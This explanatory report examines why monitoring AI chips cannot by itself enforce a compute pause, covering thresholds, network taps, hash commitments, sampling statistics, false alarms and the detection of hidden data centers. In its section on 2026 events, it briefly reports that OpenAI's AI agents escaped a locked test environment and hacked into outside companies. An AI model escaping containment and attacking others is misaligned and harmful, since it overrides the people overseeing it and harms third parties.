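# Why monitoring AI compute cannot by itself enforce a pause

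## What is a compute pause, and where does monitoring fit in it?

A compute pause is a halt, by agreement or by law, to the training of AI systems above a set amount of computation. A slowdown lets training continue under a limit on its pace or scale. Proposals for either usually include a system that tracks the chips AI depends on and checks what they are doing, because few companies or governments will hold back while a rival may be continuing in secret. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight such proposals. All eight provide for tracking chips as they leave the factory or for a registry of where chips are, and seven provide for on-site inspectors. Such a system can show that somebody has broken the limit, but other people have to stop them.

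### Compute, and why it is the usual object of control

"Compute" means both the processing power that AI needs and the chips and data centers that supply it. The unit of processing is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one step of arithmetic such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses, and the speed of a chip is the number it can perform per second (FLOP/s). Most of this arithmetic happens on AI accelerators, which are chips designed for training and running AI. Nvidia's H100 accelerator is a common yardstick, so people measure the capacity of a data center with a mixture of chips in H100-equivalents.

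Developers use compute to train AI models and to run them. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until it performs well, often over months on thousands of chips. Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, happens each time a user asks it something. A compute pause applies to training, so during a pause a data center could lawfully go on serving millions of users on the same chips that could train a banned model. Locating a data center is therefore not enough to show whether it is complying. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn of "a large leap" between locating a data center and determining how its operator uses it.

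The line between permitted and forbidden training is the compute threshold, which, as Koopmanschap and Barten note, an agreement can state either as total FLOP or as processing speed. Some arithmetic gives a feel for the quantities. Suppose that an agreement bans training runs above 10^25 FLOP. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training, and a large run might achieve 40% of that in practice. Ten thousand H100s then deliver

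10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second,

and they reach the limit after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10,000 H100-equivalents with a facility of about 10 megawatts. With twice the chips, the operator would need half the time. A limit on total FLOP thus obliges the checkers to add up work over weeks, whereas a limit on speed is closer to a count of the chips working together.

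Writers on AI governance usually give three reasons for controlling compute rather than something else: it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable.

AI hardware is detectable because it is bulky and has few uses outside AI. Thousands of accelerators need a building, cooling and a large power supply. Baker and colleagues compare hardware with electricity, algorithms and data. Electricity is also necessary for AI, but it has so many other uses that accounting for it would require intrusive monitoring of the whole economy. Algorithms and data take up almost no physical space, so an owner can hide them easily.

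Compute is excludable, meaning that suppliers can keep chips from a particular buyer, which nobody can do with a published idea. This depends on suppliers being few. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), one company, Taiwan's TSMC, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten add that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory that accelerators use, and that only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

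Compute can also be measured. Inspectors can count chips, and anyone who knows a chip's model can calculate how much it could have computed in a month.

Compute is a convenient proxy for dangerous capabilities, but Baker and colleagues point out that a rule such as "fewer than X FLOP" may only roughly capture a government's aim of preventing them. Chips and algorithms also improve, so a fixed amount of compute yields more capability each year. Baker and colleagues think compute limits probably cannot hold back any particular capability indefinitely, and see verification more as a way to oversee the most advanced systems while others prepare defenses. Their analysis covers only activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months.

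### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Suppose the operator of the 10-megawatt data center starts a banned training run. Instruments and inspectors record that the chips are present, how much power they draw and perhaps what kind of work they are doing. Collecting this information is monitoring. Analysts then compare it with the operator's declarations and the rule, and judge that a training run has passed the limit. Making that judgment is verification, and the judgment reported is a finding. The hardware, software and inspectors used for monitoring and verification make up the monitoring platform.

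There are three possible findings: the operator kept the rule, the operator broke it, or the platform could not check. If an operator refuses access, the result is the third finding. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat the refusal as a procedural breach and presume that the operator is hiding a substantive breach, as is the practice in nuclear non-proliferation.

Some governments already require developers to report on their own systems. The United Nations lists legislation or initiatives of this kind in the EU, the United States and China, but cautions that self-reporting does not replace outside verification. The platform is meant to provide that verification.

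Reporting the run does not stop the chips, though. Someone has to enforce the limit, which means stopping the violation or punishing the violator, for example by cutting the power, revoking the operator's license or imposing a penalty. In the arithmetic above, the run crosses the limit on day 29. If the platform reports it on day 30 and nobody acts, the operator will have used twice the permitted compute by day 58, even though the platform has recorded the whole run accurately.

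### Three layers, and who holds power in each

It helps to picture the whole arrangement as three layers, with the platform in the middle.

| Layer | What it consists of | Who holds power there | Part in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law and state power (top) | Domestic law, export controls, sanctions, treaties | Legislatures, regulators, courts, governments | Orders a shutdown, revokes the license, imposes the penalty |
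| Monitoring platform (middle) | Instruments, software, inspectors | The body that runs the platform, within the access others grant it | Reports the banned run |
| Physical base (bottom) | Chips, buildings, electricity | The compute operator; at one remove, chip suppliers and power companies | Keeps the run going or switches it off |

The compute operator is the company or state body that physically controls the data center. Koopmanschap and Barten observe that when all the chips are in one controlled facility, the operator can cut the electricity to all of them from a single point. They regard complete shutdown as the last resort that stays reliable when monitoring leaves doubts. Stopping a known run therefore poses little engineering difficulty, but the operator must want to stop it or answer to someone who does.

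It takes a government or court to make an unwilling operator comply. A regulator can do this to a private company on its own territory. But if the operator is a state body, or a company whose government approves of what it is doing, the people who could order the shutdown want the run to continue. That leaves pressure from other states. Baker and colleagues list the possible responses to a violation of an international agreement: ceasing to comply in return, imposing sanctions or export controls, withdrawing security guarantees or a share in AI's benefits, and, at the extreme, launching a cyber or military attack. Each of these also hurts the state that uses it, so they hope the threat alone would deter violations.

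A monitoring platform needs physical chips and buildings to observe, and a law, contract or treaty that gives its inspectors access. Others may act on its findings, but it cannot shut down the chips or penalize violators itself.

Baker and colleagues also separate verification from enforcement. In their account, organizations first declare what compute they own and how they use it, a verifier then checks the declarations, and enforcement may follow. Their study covers only the checking, after which, they write, "one still needs to penalize or stop" the offender. They note that nuclear non-proliferation assigns the two tasks to different organizations. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear facilities to verify compliance and refers apparent breaches to states for enforcement, chiefly by reporting them to the UN Security Council.

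Koopmanschap and Barten distinguish between the rules that the parties commit to, an institutional structure that enforces those rules and penalizes violations, and the technical mechanisms. They study only whether the mechanisms are technically feasible, leaving aside legal, commercial and sovereignty questions. They count export controls among these mechanisms, along with chip tracking and inspections, and describe the whole group as means to "verify and enforce." In the layers described above, however, export controls belong in the top layer, because they are legal prohibitions backed by government penalties.

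Verification and enforcement are also harder to separate when limits are built into the chips themselves. As Baker and colleagues acknowledge, a chip that physically cannot run a forbidden job both verifies compliance and enforces it.

### Why the question became practical in 2026

For some years, mostly specialists discussed a pause. In 2026, people inside the leading AI companies began asking for the means to slow down, because AI had started to speed up its own development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, reported that Claude, its AI model, had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. It also described a possible endpoint, recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor. Anthropic wrote, in a passage that Scientific American quotes, that it would be good for the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily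 ..." frontier development.

In a passage quoted in Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts*, Anthropic says this option requires systems that let developers confirm that others around the world have really stopped or slowed, and that no bad actor is using the slowdown to get ahead in secret. If such systems existed, Anthropic expects that it would slow or pause too, provided that the other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. This conditional promise includes no penalty for a developer who cheats, except that Anthropic would probably stop holding back.

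In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier," according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. They wrote that each company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, according to the text thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. They did not ask for a pause, as The Decoder noted in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Their request specifies neither verification nor enforcement, though "governance tools" could include both. Fortune (2026), reporting on the letter, discussed both verifying that a slowdown is happening and holding every company to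 the same rules at the same time.

An accident that same month gave the letter some weight. OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development," according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

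In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies admit outside evaluators with employee-like access, that companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and that their governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He calls the evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to pacing. They would work inside the companies rather than track chips, but both methods are ways to verify compliance. He wants governments to require the evaluators at every frontier company, and says that some forms of coordination will need government support. He also backs restrictions on advanced chips going to China, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports.

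Amodei cites the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks as a precedent. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank regulators have an effect only because serious government penalties back them. The objection is fair against evaluators whose only authority comes from the company that invited them, and it applies equally to a platform that monitors chips.

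Amodei does not want a compute pause in the strict sense. He wrote in September that pacing does not mean halting model training, and in a November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable." The sequel goes further on enforcement by outlining legislation. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), independent testers would examine new models and the government could block those it deemed unsafe. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

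## What can a monitoring platform observe and report?

Suppose that the operator of the 10-megawatt data center declares its training run instead of hiding it. It has 10,000 H100s, it will train one model for 23 days, and the run will use 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is under the limit of 10^25. Baker and colleagues divide the job of checking such a declaration into four subgoals:

1. The run happened as the operator described it.
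2. The run, as described, obeys the rules.
3. The operator's known chips did no other large-scale work.
4. Nobody has a large stock of chips hidden elsewhere.

A cheater will target the subgoal where cheating is least likely to be detected, so the whole arrangement is about as strong as its weakest part. Nothing installed in this data center can meet the fourth subgoal, which concerns undeclared facilities.

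Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could cover all four subgoals if complete. One layer would use security features inside the chips to log what the chips do. Two use devices outside the chips, namely network taps, which intercept the data that chips exchange, and analog sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. The personnel layers are closest to ready, but a whistleblower program works only if enough people know about the violation and one of them is willing to talk. The technical layers could provide firmer evidence, but Baker and colleagues expect that operators could probably get around them until research makes substantial progress.

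Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a June 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a system built mainly on network taps. Cankaya designed it for rival states that don't trust each other's inspectors or electronics. The draft follows a request that a user sends to a finished model as it passes through the system. A training run would take the same route with some changes, the most important at the taps.

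### From the declaration to a sealed record

The declaration does not prove anything about the run, but it commits the operator to specific quantities and dates that others can test. Current regulation hardly goes further. According to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), none of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom has set up an independent technical means of checking the compute figures that developers report.

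Inspectors can then count the chips to calculate the most computation the data center could have done. At their full theoretical speed, 10,000 H100s perform 10^19 FLOP per second, or 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 23 days. That is twice the limit, so the count is consistent with either the declared run or a serious violation. Power meters narrow the range by showing how hard the chips were working. But Ansari points out that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modeling, and nobody has published a false-positive rate for detecting training this way.

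To learn more, the platform needs the data moving through the cables. A network tap copies this traffic without interrupting it. The simplest device for copying the light in an optical cable is a pair of fused glass fibers, which both sides can inspect under a microscope. In Cankaya's design, guards, sensors and enclosures surround a group of chips so that data can get in and out only through tapped cables.

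When the chips are serving a finished model, the group can be as small as a few hundred, because little needs to cross the boundary except requests, answers and files. Training is harder to enclose because thousands of chips must keep exchanging intermediate results. Cankaya's two options are to draw the boundary around the whole cluster or to tap the internal cables that link the chips to each other and to storage. Those cables carry so much data that the taps would probably have to sample it at random. Nobody has yet established whether simple optical splitters work on such fast links under realistic conditions, but the engineering firm Amodo Design is studying this.

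The taps show what data crossed the boundary and when, but analysts still have to infer what the chips did with it. An operator might also smuggle data past the taps by radio or along the power lines. Cankaya thinks defenders can realistically hold such leaks below kilobits per second, but not eliminate them.

The copied traffic contains trade secrets and customers' data, so the tap computes a hash of each group of data packets and sends only the hashes out of the building. A hash is a short string that anyone with the data can recompute, but nobody can reconstruct the data from it. Changing even one bit of the data changes the hash. The verifier and the operator both store the hashes. The operator also keeps the original data and recomputes the hashes to check that the tap has sent out nothing else. The operator then writes a manifest stating what each stretch of hashes represents, such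 as a file of training data or a saved copy of the model.

Once the hash is stored, the operator cannot replace the traffic record undetected, because the new version would not match the hash. Cryptographers call this a commitment. It does not establish what the traffic means, so the manifest remains the operator's own claim until somebody tests it.

A commitment is also only as trustworthy as the tap that made it. Researchers have sabotaged chips during manufacture in ways that are nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope, so Cankaya advises against trying to build a processor that both sides would trust. Instead, each side would use its own processors, and the two would compare results. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sets out an architecture for such a tap. It covers the first and third subgoals but leaves the content of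 the rules and the search for hidden chips to other methods.

### How random sampling catches false records

Re-running all the data center's work would take roughly as much compute as doing it the first time, so the verifier checks a random sample. It can pick committed records at any later time and challenge the operator to produce the data behind them.

Let f be the fraction of records that are false. One random check misses the false records with probability 1 − f, and n checks all miss them with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

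1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 1% of the records are false, 300 random checks have a 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one false record. The formula doesn't depend on the total number of records, so 300 checks work as well in a large data center as in a small one. Rarer violations take more checks to find. If only 0.1% of the records are false, 300 checks have a 26% chance of finding one, and reaching 95% takes about 3,000.

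To hide an overrun large enough to matter under a limit on total compute, an operator must falsify many records, so a few random checks are likely to catch it. Suppose the operator keeps training past the limit until the run reaches 10^25 FLOP, and labels the last 2 × 10^24 FLOP as ordinary service to customers. If each record covers an equal amount of computation, a fifth of the run's records are false, and 14 random checks would have about a 96% chance of catching at least one.

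The formula assumes that checking a false record always reveals that it is false, and that the operator cannot predict which records the verifier will choose. It does not cover work that never passed a tap, because there is no record of that work to draw.

Cankaya relies on the cryptographic concept of a covert adversary, who will cheat only if the cheating can stay secret. Cheating stops being worthwhile for this adversary when the probability of detection, multiplied by the penalty for being caught, exceeds the expected gain. More checks raise the probability of detection, but the penalty has to come from whoever responds to the finding.

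### Re-running part of the run

The operator feeds the original data for the records the verifier has chosen into an auditing room inside the operator's own data center. The room connects to outside networks only through controlled links, and the verifier's challenges arrive over a one-way link. The room contains at least three separate computer systems from different suppliers, including one that the operator trusts, one that the verifier trusts, and one that a third party trusts.

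Each system recomputes the hashes, rebuilds the files, compares them with the manifest and then repeats the computation that the operator claims to have performed. For the declared training run, it would start from one saved copy of the model, feed in the same data in the same order, and check whether this produces the next saved copy. The approach comes from proof-of-learning, in which developers log snapshots of a model during training so that someone else can replay segments of the training. According to Ansari, no one has yet developed provably secure and efficient protocols of this kind for regulators.

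Exact repetition is difficult because AI chips round numbers, and adding the same numbers in a different order can round them differently. Cankaya proposes that the operator record the chip model, the software versions, the exact model weights, how the work was divided among chips and how many inputs were processed together. An emulator could then reproduce the original rounding on other hardware. Cankaya has demonstrated this for running Qwen3 4B, a small language model, and calls the emulator a proof of concept. Repeating steps from a frontier training run would be a much larger task.

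If the results match, the recorded computation does produce the recorded output, which mostly achieves the first subgoal. A determined operator might still design code or data to fool a partial re-run, and Baker and colleagues list detecting such tricks as an unsolved research problem. The work required for the second subgoal depends on the rule. Under a compute limit, analysts mainly have to add up operations, while a ban on training models for cyberattack would require them to judge what the model and its data are for.

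The three systems then compare their verdicts. They release a result only if they agree, and it discloses as little as possible, perhaps just the hashes of suspicious records. Cankaya describes three ways in which the procedure can break off:

- The operator cannot produce the data, or the data do not match the hash. The operator has then failed the challenge outright.
- The re-run gives a different output. Either the operator misdescribed the job or something went wrong technically.
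- The three systems disagree. No result leaves the room, and the disagreement itself prompts an investigation.

What an investigation would involve is a partly political question that Cankaya leaves open.

If the declared run passes 300 checks, the sampled records match the declaration, and the verifier can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of this data center's records are false. This holds only if the taps were sound and nothing bypassed them, and it does not establish that the operator kept the rule.

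Cankaya's fallback is to replace the auditing room with zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that lets the operator show that a computation was done correctly without revealing the data to the verifier's machines. One published system, zkLLM, needed 803 seconds on a single Nvidia A100 chip to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, but only a sample of the work would need proofs. Cankaya calculates that in a fleet of 200,000 chips, 100 of them could produce about 11,000 such proofs a day. If none failed, the verifier could be 95% confident that no more than 0.028% of the fleet's work that day broke the rules. The calculation covers only the use of finished models, and training would need a separate one.

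### Why an alarm is not yet a violation

A missing record is fairly clear evidence that something is wrong, but many of a platform's other signals are statistical. The best-known example is workload classification, in which software estimates whether a job is AI training from its power consumption, network traffic, and chip and memory activity. Ansari reports that classifiers trained on collections such as the MIT Supercloud Dataset have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures.

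That result comes from cooperative cloud environments, where customers were not disguising their work. Nobody has systematically tested how far accuracy drops when an operator disguises a training run as another workload. Ansari adds that accuracy also drops when the operator spreads training over several cloud providers. A compute pause also requires more than recognizing training, because small training runs remain legal.

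Even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms when violations are rare. As an illustration, suppose a platform screens 10,000 workloads, of which 10 are prohibited. The classifier flags 95% of the prohibited ones (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 5% of the lawful ones (its false-positive rate).

| | Workloads | Share flagged | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 10 | 95% | 9.5 |
| Lawful | 9,990 | 5% | 499.5 |
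| Total | 10,000 | | 509 |

Fewer than 2% of the roughly 510 alarms are real, so a regulator who revoked a license at every alarm would almost always be wrong.

A second test helps if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. Applying one with the same error rates to the flagged workloads would leave about 34 alarms, roughly a quarter of them real. After a third such test, almost 90% of the remaining alarms would be real. This is a good reason to use several of Baker and colleagues' layers. But errors are often related. A physics simulation that draws power like a training run may also move data like one, and will then trigger both tests.

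The re-execution step can give false alarms too. Cankaya notes that a mismatch alone does not show whether the cause was a cheating attempt, a bit flipped by a cosmic ray or a mistake in the auditing software. The agreement would soon collapse if verifiers treated every malfunction as cheating, but cheaters have less to fear if they can pass off every anomaly as a malfunction. Cankaya therefore wants both sides to test the system for typical errors beforehand and to agree on a procedure that reveals more evidence step by step until they can attribute the problem to error or to malice. Somebody has to investigate an alarm and judge its cause before anyone can justify a shutdown or a penalty.

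### What exists today, and what is still on paper

Ansari rates mechanisms for governing compute on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" means production systems or working prototypes exist, and "near-term" means the remaining work is engineering. "Requires R&D" means the idea is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" means there is no clear path to one. When versions of a mechanism differ in maturity, Ansari gives both ratings.

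| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| **Monitoring** | | |
| Cloud providers' usage and billing records | Currently deployable | Misses privately owned data centers |
| Workload classification | Currently deployable with cooperative clouds; near-term against evasion | Untested against deliberate disguise |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term | Customers can split work among providers |
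| Power monitoring | Currently deployable for coarse detection; near-term for identifying AI | Other heavy computing looks similar |
| Metering built into chips | Requires R&D | No functional prototype |
| Chip location tracking | Near-term in software; requires R&D in tamper-resistant hardware | Dedicated equipment might fake a location |
| Chip registry and supply-chain tracking | Near-term for a registry; currently deployable for trade data | Secure chip identification needs more research |
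| **Verification** | | |
| Secure zones inside chips that attest to a workload | Requires R&D | Does not yet cover many AI chips working together |
| Cryptographic proof of training | Requires R&D | Protocols are at an early stage |
| Tamper-proof companion processor (FlexHEG) | Requires R&D | Strong physical security could take years |
| Attestation tied to a chip license | Requires R&D; near-term if built on existing products | Not yet resistant to states with physical access |
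| Joint cryptographic approval of training runs | Speculative | No prototype |
| Physical inspection | Currently deployable | Labor-intensive and not continuous |

Most of the monitoring methods could start soon in some form, but physical inspection is the only verification method ready now. So a platform built today could collect a good deal of information about the declared run but would depend heavily on people to judge whether the declaration was true. Ansari's list has no separate entry for network taps, which are central to Cankaya's design.

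In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published by the Safe AI Forum in November 2026, Shih, Song and colleagues divide verification into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches. They consider the three complementary and caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity. The labels suggest that oversight relies on people with access, proof on evidence that others can check, and infrastructure on the hardware where the work takes place.

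Oversight is the most mature of the three. Inspectors and auditors need no new technology to count chips, read logs and question staff, and the United Nations lists legal protection for whistleblowers as a verification mechanism. But people can visit only a limited number of sites, and they see only what the operator's staff show or tell them. Auditors also differ in how thoroughly they can investigate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes AI Assurance Levels, which standardize what an audit can conclude. It recommends the first level as a baseline for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. As Ansari describes it, the fourth and highest level includes short-notice inspections, destructive testing of sample hardware and continuous monitoring for active deception. Its designers say it is not yet feasible.

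Proof-based methods can reveal less of the operator's business than a human audit would, and a mathematical check gives the same result whoever performs it. Hashing is routine, but researchers have demonstrated re-execution and zero-knowledge proofs on models much smaller than those at the frontier. Verifiers cannot use a proof about a declared run to detect a run the operator left out, so they also need some assurance that the records are complete.

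Infrastructure can supply that assurance, but it requires installing and guarding equipment in every monitored facility. Many of the parts already exist. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, used 60 devices to tap and timestamp traffic on its Frankfurt network, according to Cankaya. Researchers at Rice University have built a programmable network switch that strips hidden messages out of traffic. Nobody has yet hardwired its functions into a simpler circuit, which Cankaya thinks a treaty between rivals would probably require. Amodo Design has run first experiments on memory wiping, in which a verifier fills a machine's memory with random data so that no hidden model can remain.

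Early results with the parts do not show that a combined system would hold back training. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers checks meant to confirm that data centers are only running finished models, as they could lawfully do during a pause. To be confident that such checks would slow training substantially, its author would want at least one of the following:

- The checks account for more than 95% of all computation.
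- The verifier wipes the chips' memory every few minutes.
- Re-running outputs reduces the capacity for hidden communication to below 0.01%.

The author knew of no prototype that met any of these standards. The second standard looks especially demanding because Cankaya estimates that filling the working memory of one group of chips takes tens of minutes, longer than the proposed interval between wipes.

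Cankaya's system, from the taps to the auditing room, is still a draft. Cankaya wants critics to look for weaknesses in the written design before anyone tries to break it in a laboratory. The draft does not explain how the two sides would install the equipment securely.

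## What compute can escape the platform's view?

Everything in Cankaya's design, from the fiber taps to the auditing room, would sit in a building whose operator supplies the electricity and decides who enters. AI chips don't need a network tap to work. If the operator of the 10-megawatt data center cut the taps and locked out the inspectors, it could still run its 10,000 H100s at full speed.

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) sort ten methods by whose cooperation they need. A state can use satellites, energy monitoring, customs records, financial intelligence and whistleblowers without its rival's approval. Inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers need the approval of the country under inspection. Tracking and reporting functions inside chips need an agreement that covers the hardware. If an operator expels the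 inspectors, most of the remaining methods are in the first group. Those methods might show that the operator's data center still draws 10 megawatts. Wasil and colleagues think analysts could roughly estimate FLOP from energy use, but perhaps only well enough to catch large violations.

The verifier keeps the hashes it has collected, so the operator cannot rewrite the record of the earlier part of the run. But the platform has no record of what happens after the disconnection. The expulsion is itself evidence, and it would count against the operator under the presumption that Baker and colleagues suggest. It does not slow the chips, just as North Korea's expulsion of nuclear inspectors in 2002 alarmed other governments without closing its reactor.

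Other governments may have very little time to respond. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis has the most computing power of any data center in Epoch AI's catalogue, equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s. If the whole site worked on one run at the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, it would perform 10^25 FLOP in a little over six hours. A limit of 10^27 FLOP would give other governments about 26 days.

### Three tasks, and what each takes for granted

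The discussion so far has covered only chips in known locations. Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under control. They divide the work into three tasks: preventing the misuse of monitored chips, bringing new chips into monitored facilities, and finding hidden capacity.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that an agreement could prevent misuse, because complete shutdown remains an option when monitoring leaves doubts. A lower compute threshold doesn't weaken this much, since the regime covers each chip individually, although the cost rises as more operators become able to break the rule. They assume that the controls are in place and that the operator carries out the shutdown, which cannot be assumed of an operator who has just expelled the inspectors. They also do not examine how the United States and China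 would check each other's enforcement at home.

They also think governments could bring new chips under control with today's supply chain. If that worked, searchers would need to look only for chips that existed when the agreement began. Owners would declare most of these on joining, so searchers would have to find only the rest.

They expect finding hidden capacity to be the first task to fail as the threshold falls. The other two tasks involve chips that somebody already knows exist. A search has to pick out a data center from all the other buildings in a country, and a smaller data center resembles more of them, and more closely. If the search fails, they write, "the regime monitors only the compute that actors choose to show."

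The eight proposals in the comparison give the least attention to finding hidden capacity. The comparison's tables list 8 kinds of policy for it, compared with 15 for preventing misuse and 11 for controlling new chips. Two of the proposals, *Keep the Future Human* and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, have no policy for finding hidden capacity.

### How much AI compute has anyone located?

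Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, keeps a public catalogue of large AI data centers. Its *Methodology* explains that the institute's researchers find candidate sites through company announcements, news reports and older databases, then look for the sites in satellite images and read construction permits. They use the cooling equipment on a building to estimate how much heat the chips inside give off, and from that, how many chips there are.

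Koopmanschap and Barten report that the facilities Epoch AI located hold 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI's 20.2 million figure is for H100-equivalents sold through 2025, so it measures computing capacity, not the number of physical chips. The 15% matches the share in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which covered 13 U.S. sites with about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by then.

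The share has since grown quickly. Epoch put it at 26% in March 2026, with 5.2 million of the 20.2 million located. By September the catalogue covered 86 sites and 44% of global AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The estimate for December 3 is 46%, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. This threefold rise in 13 months suggests the original 15% was low mostly because of where Epoch had looked. Even so, after a year of open searching, the location of more than half of the world's AI compute may still be unknown. Epoch says the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount.

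More of the compute has a known owner. Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's data, report that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million belong to identified companies. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says its researchers estimate total sales from chip companies' earnings reports, analysts and the press, then divide the total among buyers using similar sources. They do not track individual chips, and the result does not show which country a chip is in, let alone which building. The data is most informative about the largest companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the total at the end of 2025.

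That leaves about 4.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch attributes 1.12 million of them to Chinese companies, a figure that excludes smuggled chips. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, government-backed projects, businesses, research laboratories and unknown buyers. Most of these owners have no obvious reason to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving on the order of a million H100-equivalents unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. It is rough because it comes from subtracting one estimate from another. It is also high, since a million H100-equivalents would fill 100 data centers like the one in the example.

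### How small a data center can outsiders recognize?

Koopmanschap and Barten look for each detection method's "breaking point", the size at which it stops working. For satellites, the main clue is cooling equipment that is unusually large for the building, and this clue disappears as the data center shrinks. A data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat but needs a building of only about 2,000 square meters. Among US commercial buildings of up to about 18,500 square meters, only 3% have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

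| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Data centers worldwide with at least this much power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large water-cooled plant, unusual for a building this size | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Similar to that of a hospital or hotel | Somewhere between the other two rows |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary commercial air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 |

The counts come from Pilz and Heim's *Compute at Scale* (2023), which warns that the first count is probably too low. They also understate how many sites a search would have to cover, because factories, cryptocurrency mines and large hospitals draw steady power too. Millions of ordinary businesses each use about as much electricity as a 100-kilowatt data center.

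The figure of 10 megawatts is based on one test. Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), a program that recognizes data centers in satellite images, found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample. It missed four facilities, with capacities between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that facilities of about 10,000 H100-equivalents are still mostly detectable if nobody conceals them, and that detection gets much harder below that size.

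This boundary is best treated as approximate, because in a search of a whole country, false alarms could outnumber real finds, as they do with workload classifiers. Cooling equipment also isn't always visible. Epoch notes that Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious cooling fans outside, though one can house tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. It expects such designs to become less practical as chips pack more power into the same space.

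Koopmanschap and Barten stress that they rely on a single open-source analysis. That analysis shows that detection is possible at 10,000 H100-equivalents but does not establish the smallest size that a determined search could find. Intelligence agencies may have abilities that no public research reflects, in which case the estimate could be too pessimistic.

Koopmanschap and Barten say that if an operator actively hides a site, nobody can fully rule out facilities of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents. They think the larger size would be difficult to hide. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten also say that there is little research on concealment, so the range is very uncertain.

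Baker and colleagues are more hopeful about methods that don't depend on a building's appearance. Whistleblower programs and chain-of-custody checks, which follow chips from one holder to the next, could work even if the chips were spread over fairly small clusters. Suppliers of the many other specialized parts in data centers also keep records. Koopmanschap and Barten agree that such sources could fill gaps but expect them to become less effective too as facilities shrink, because a smaller facility employs fewer people and leaves fewer traces.

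This uncertainty carries over to the platform's findings, because a report that a country kept the rule covers only the chips the platform knows about. The platform can add that searchers found no others, but how much to trust that depends on how large a hidden facility would have to be to matter.

### Why the size that matters is falling

That size depends first on where the agreement sets its limit. Four of the eight proposals, all from 2025, forbid training above a specified total amount of compute. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* set this limit at 10^27 FLOP, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* at 10^25, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* at 10^24. The table shows how many H100s would reach each limit in 100 days at 40% efficiency.

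| Limit (FLOP) | H100s needed to reach it in 100 days | Compared with the 10,000 that outsiders can mostly detect |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | About 290,000 | 29 times larger |
| 10^25 | About 2,900 | Less than a third |
| 10^24 | About 290 | About one thirty-fifth |

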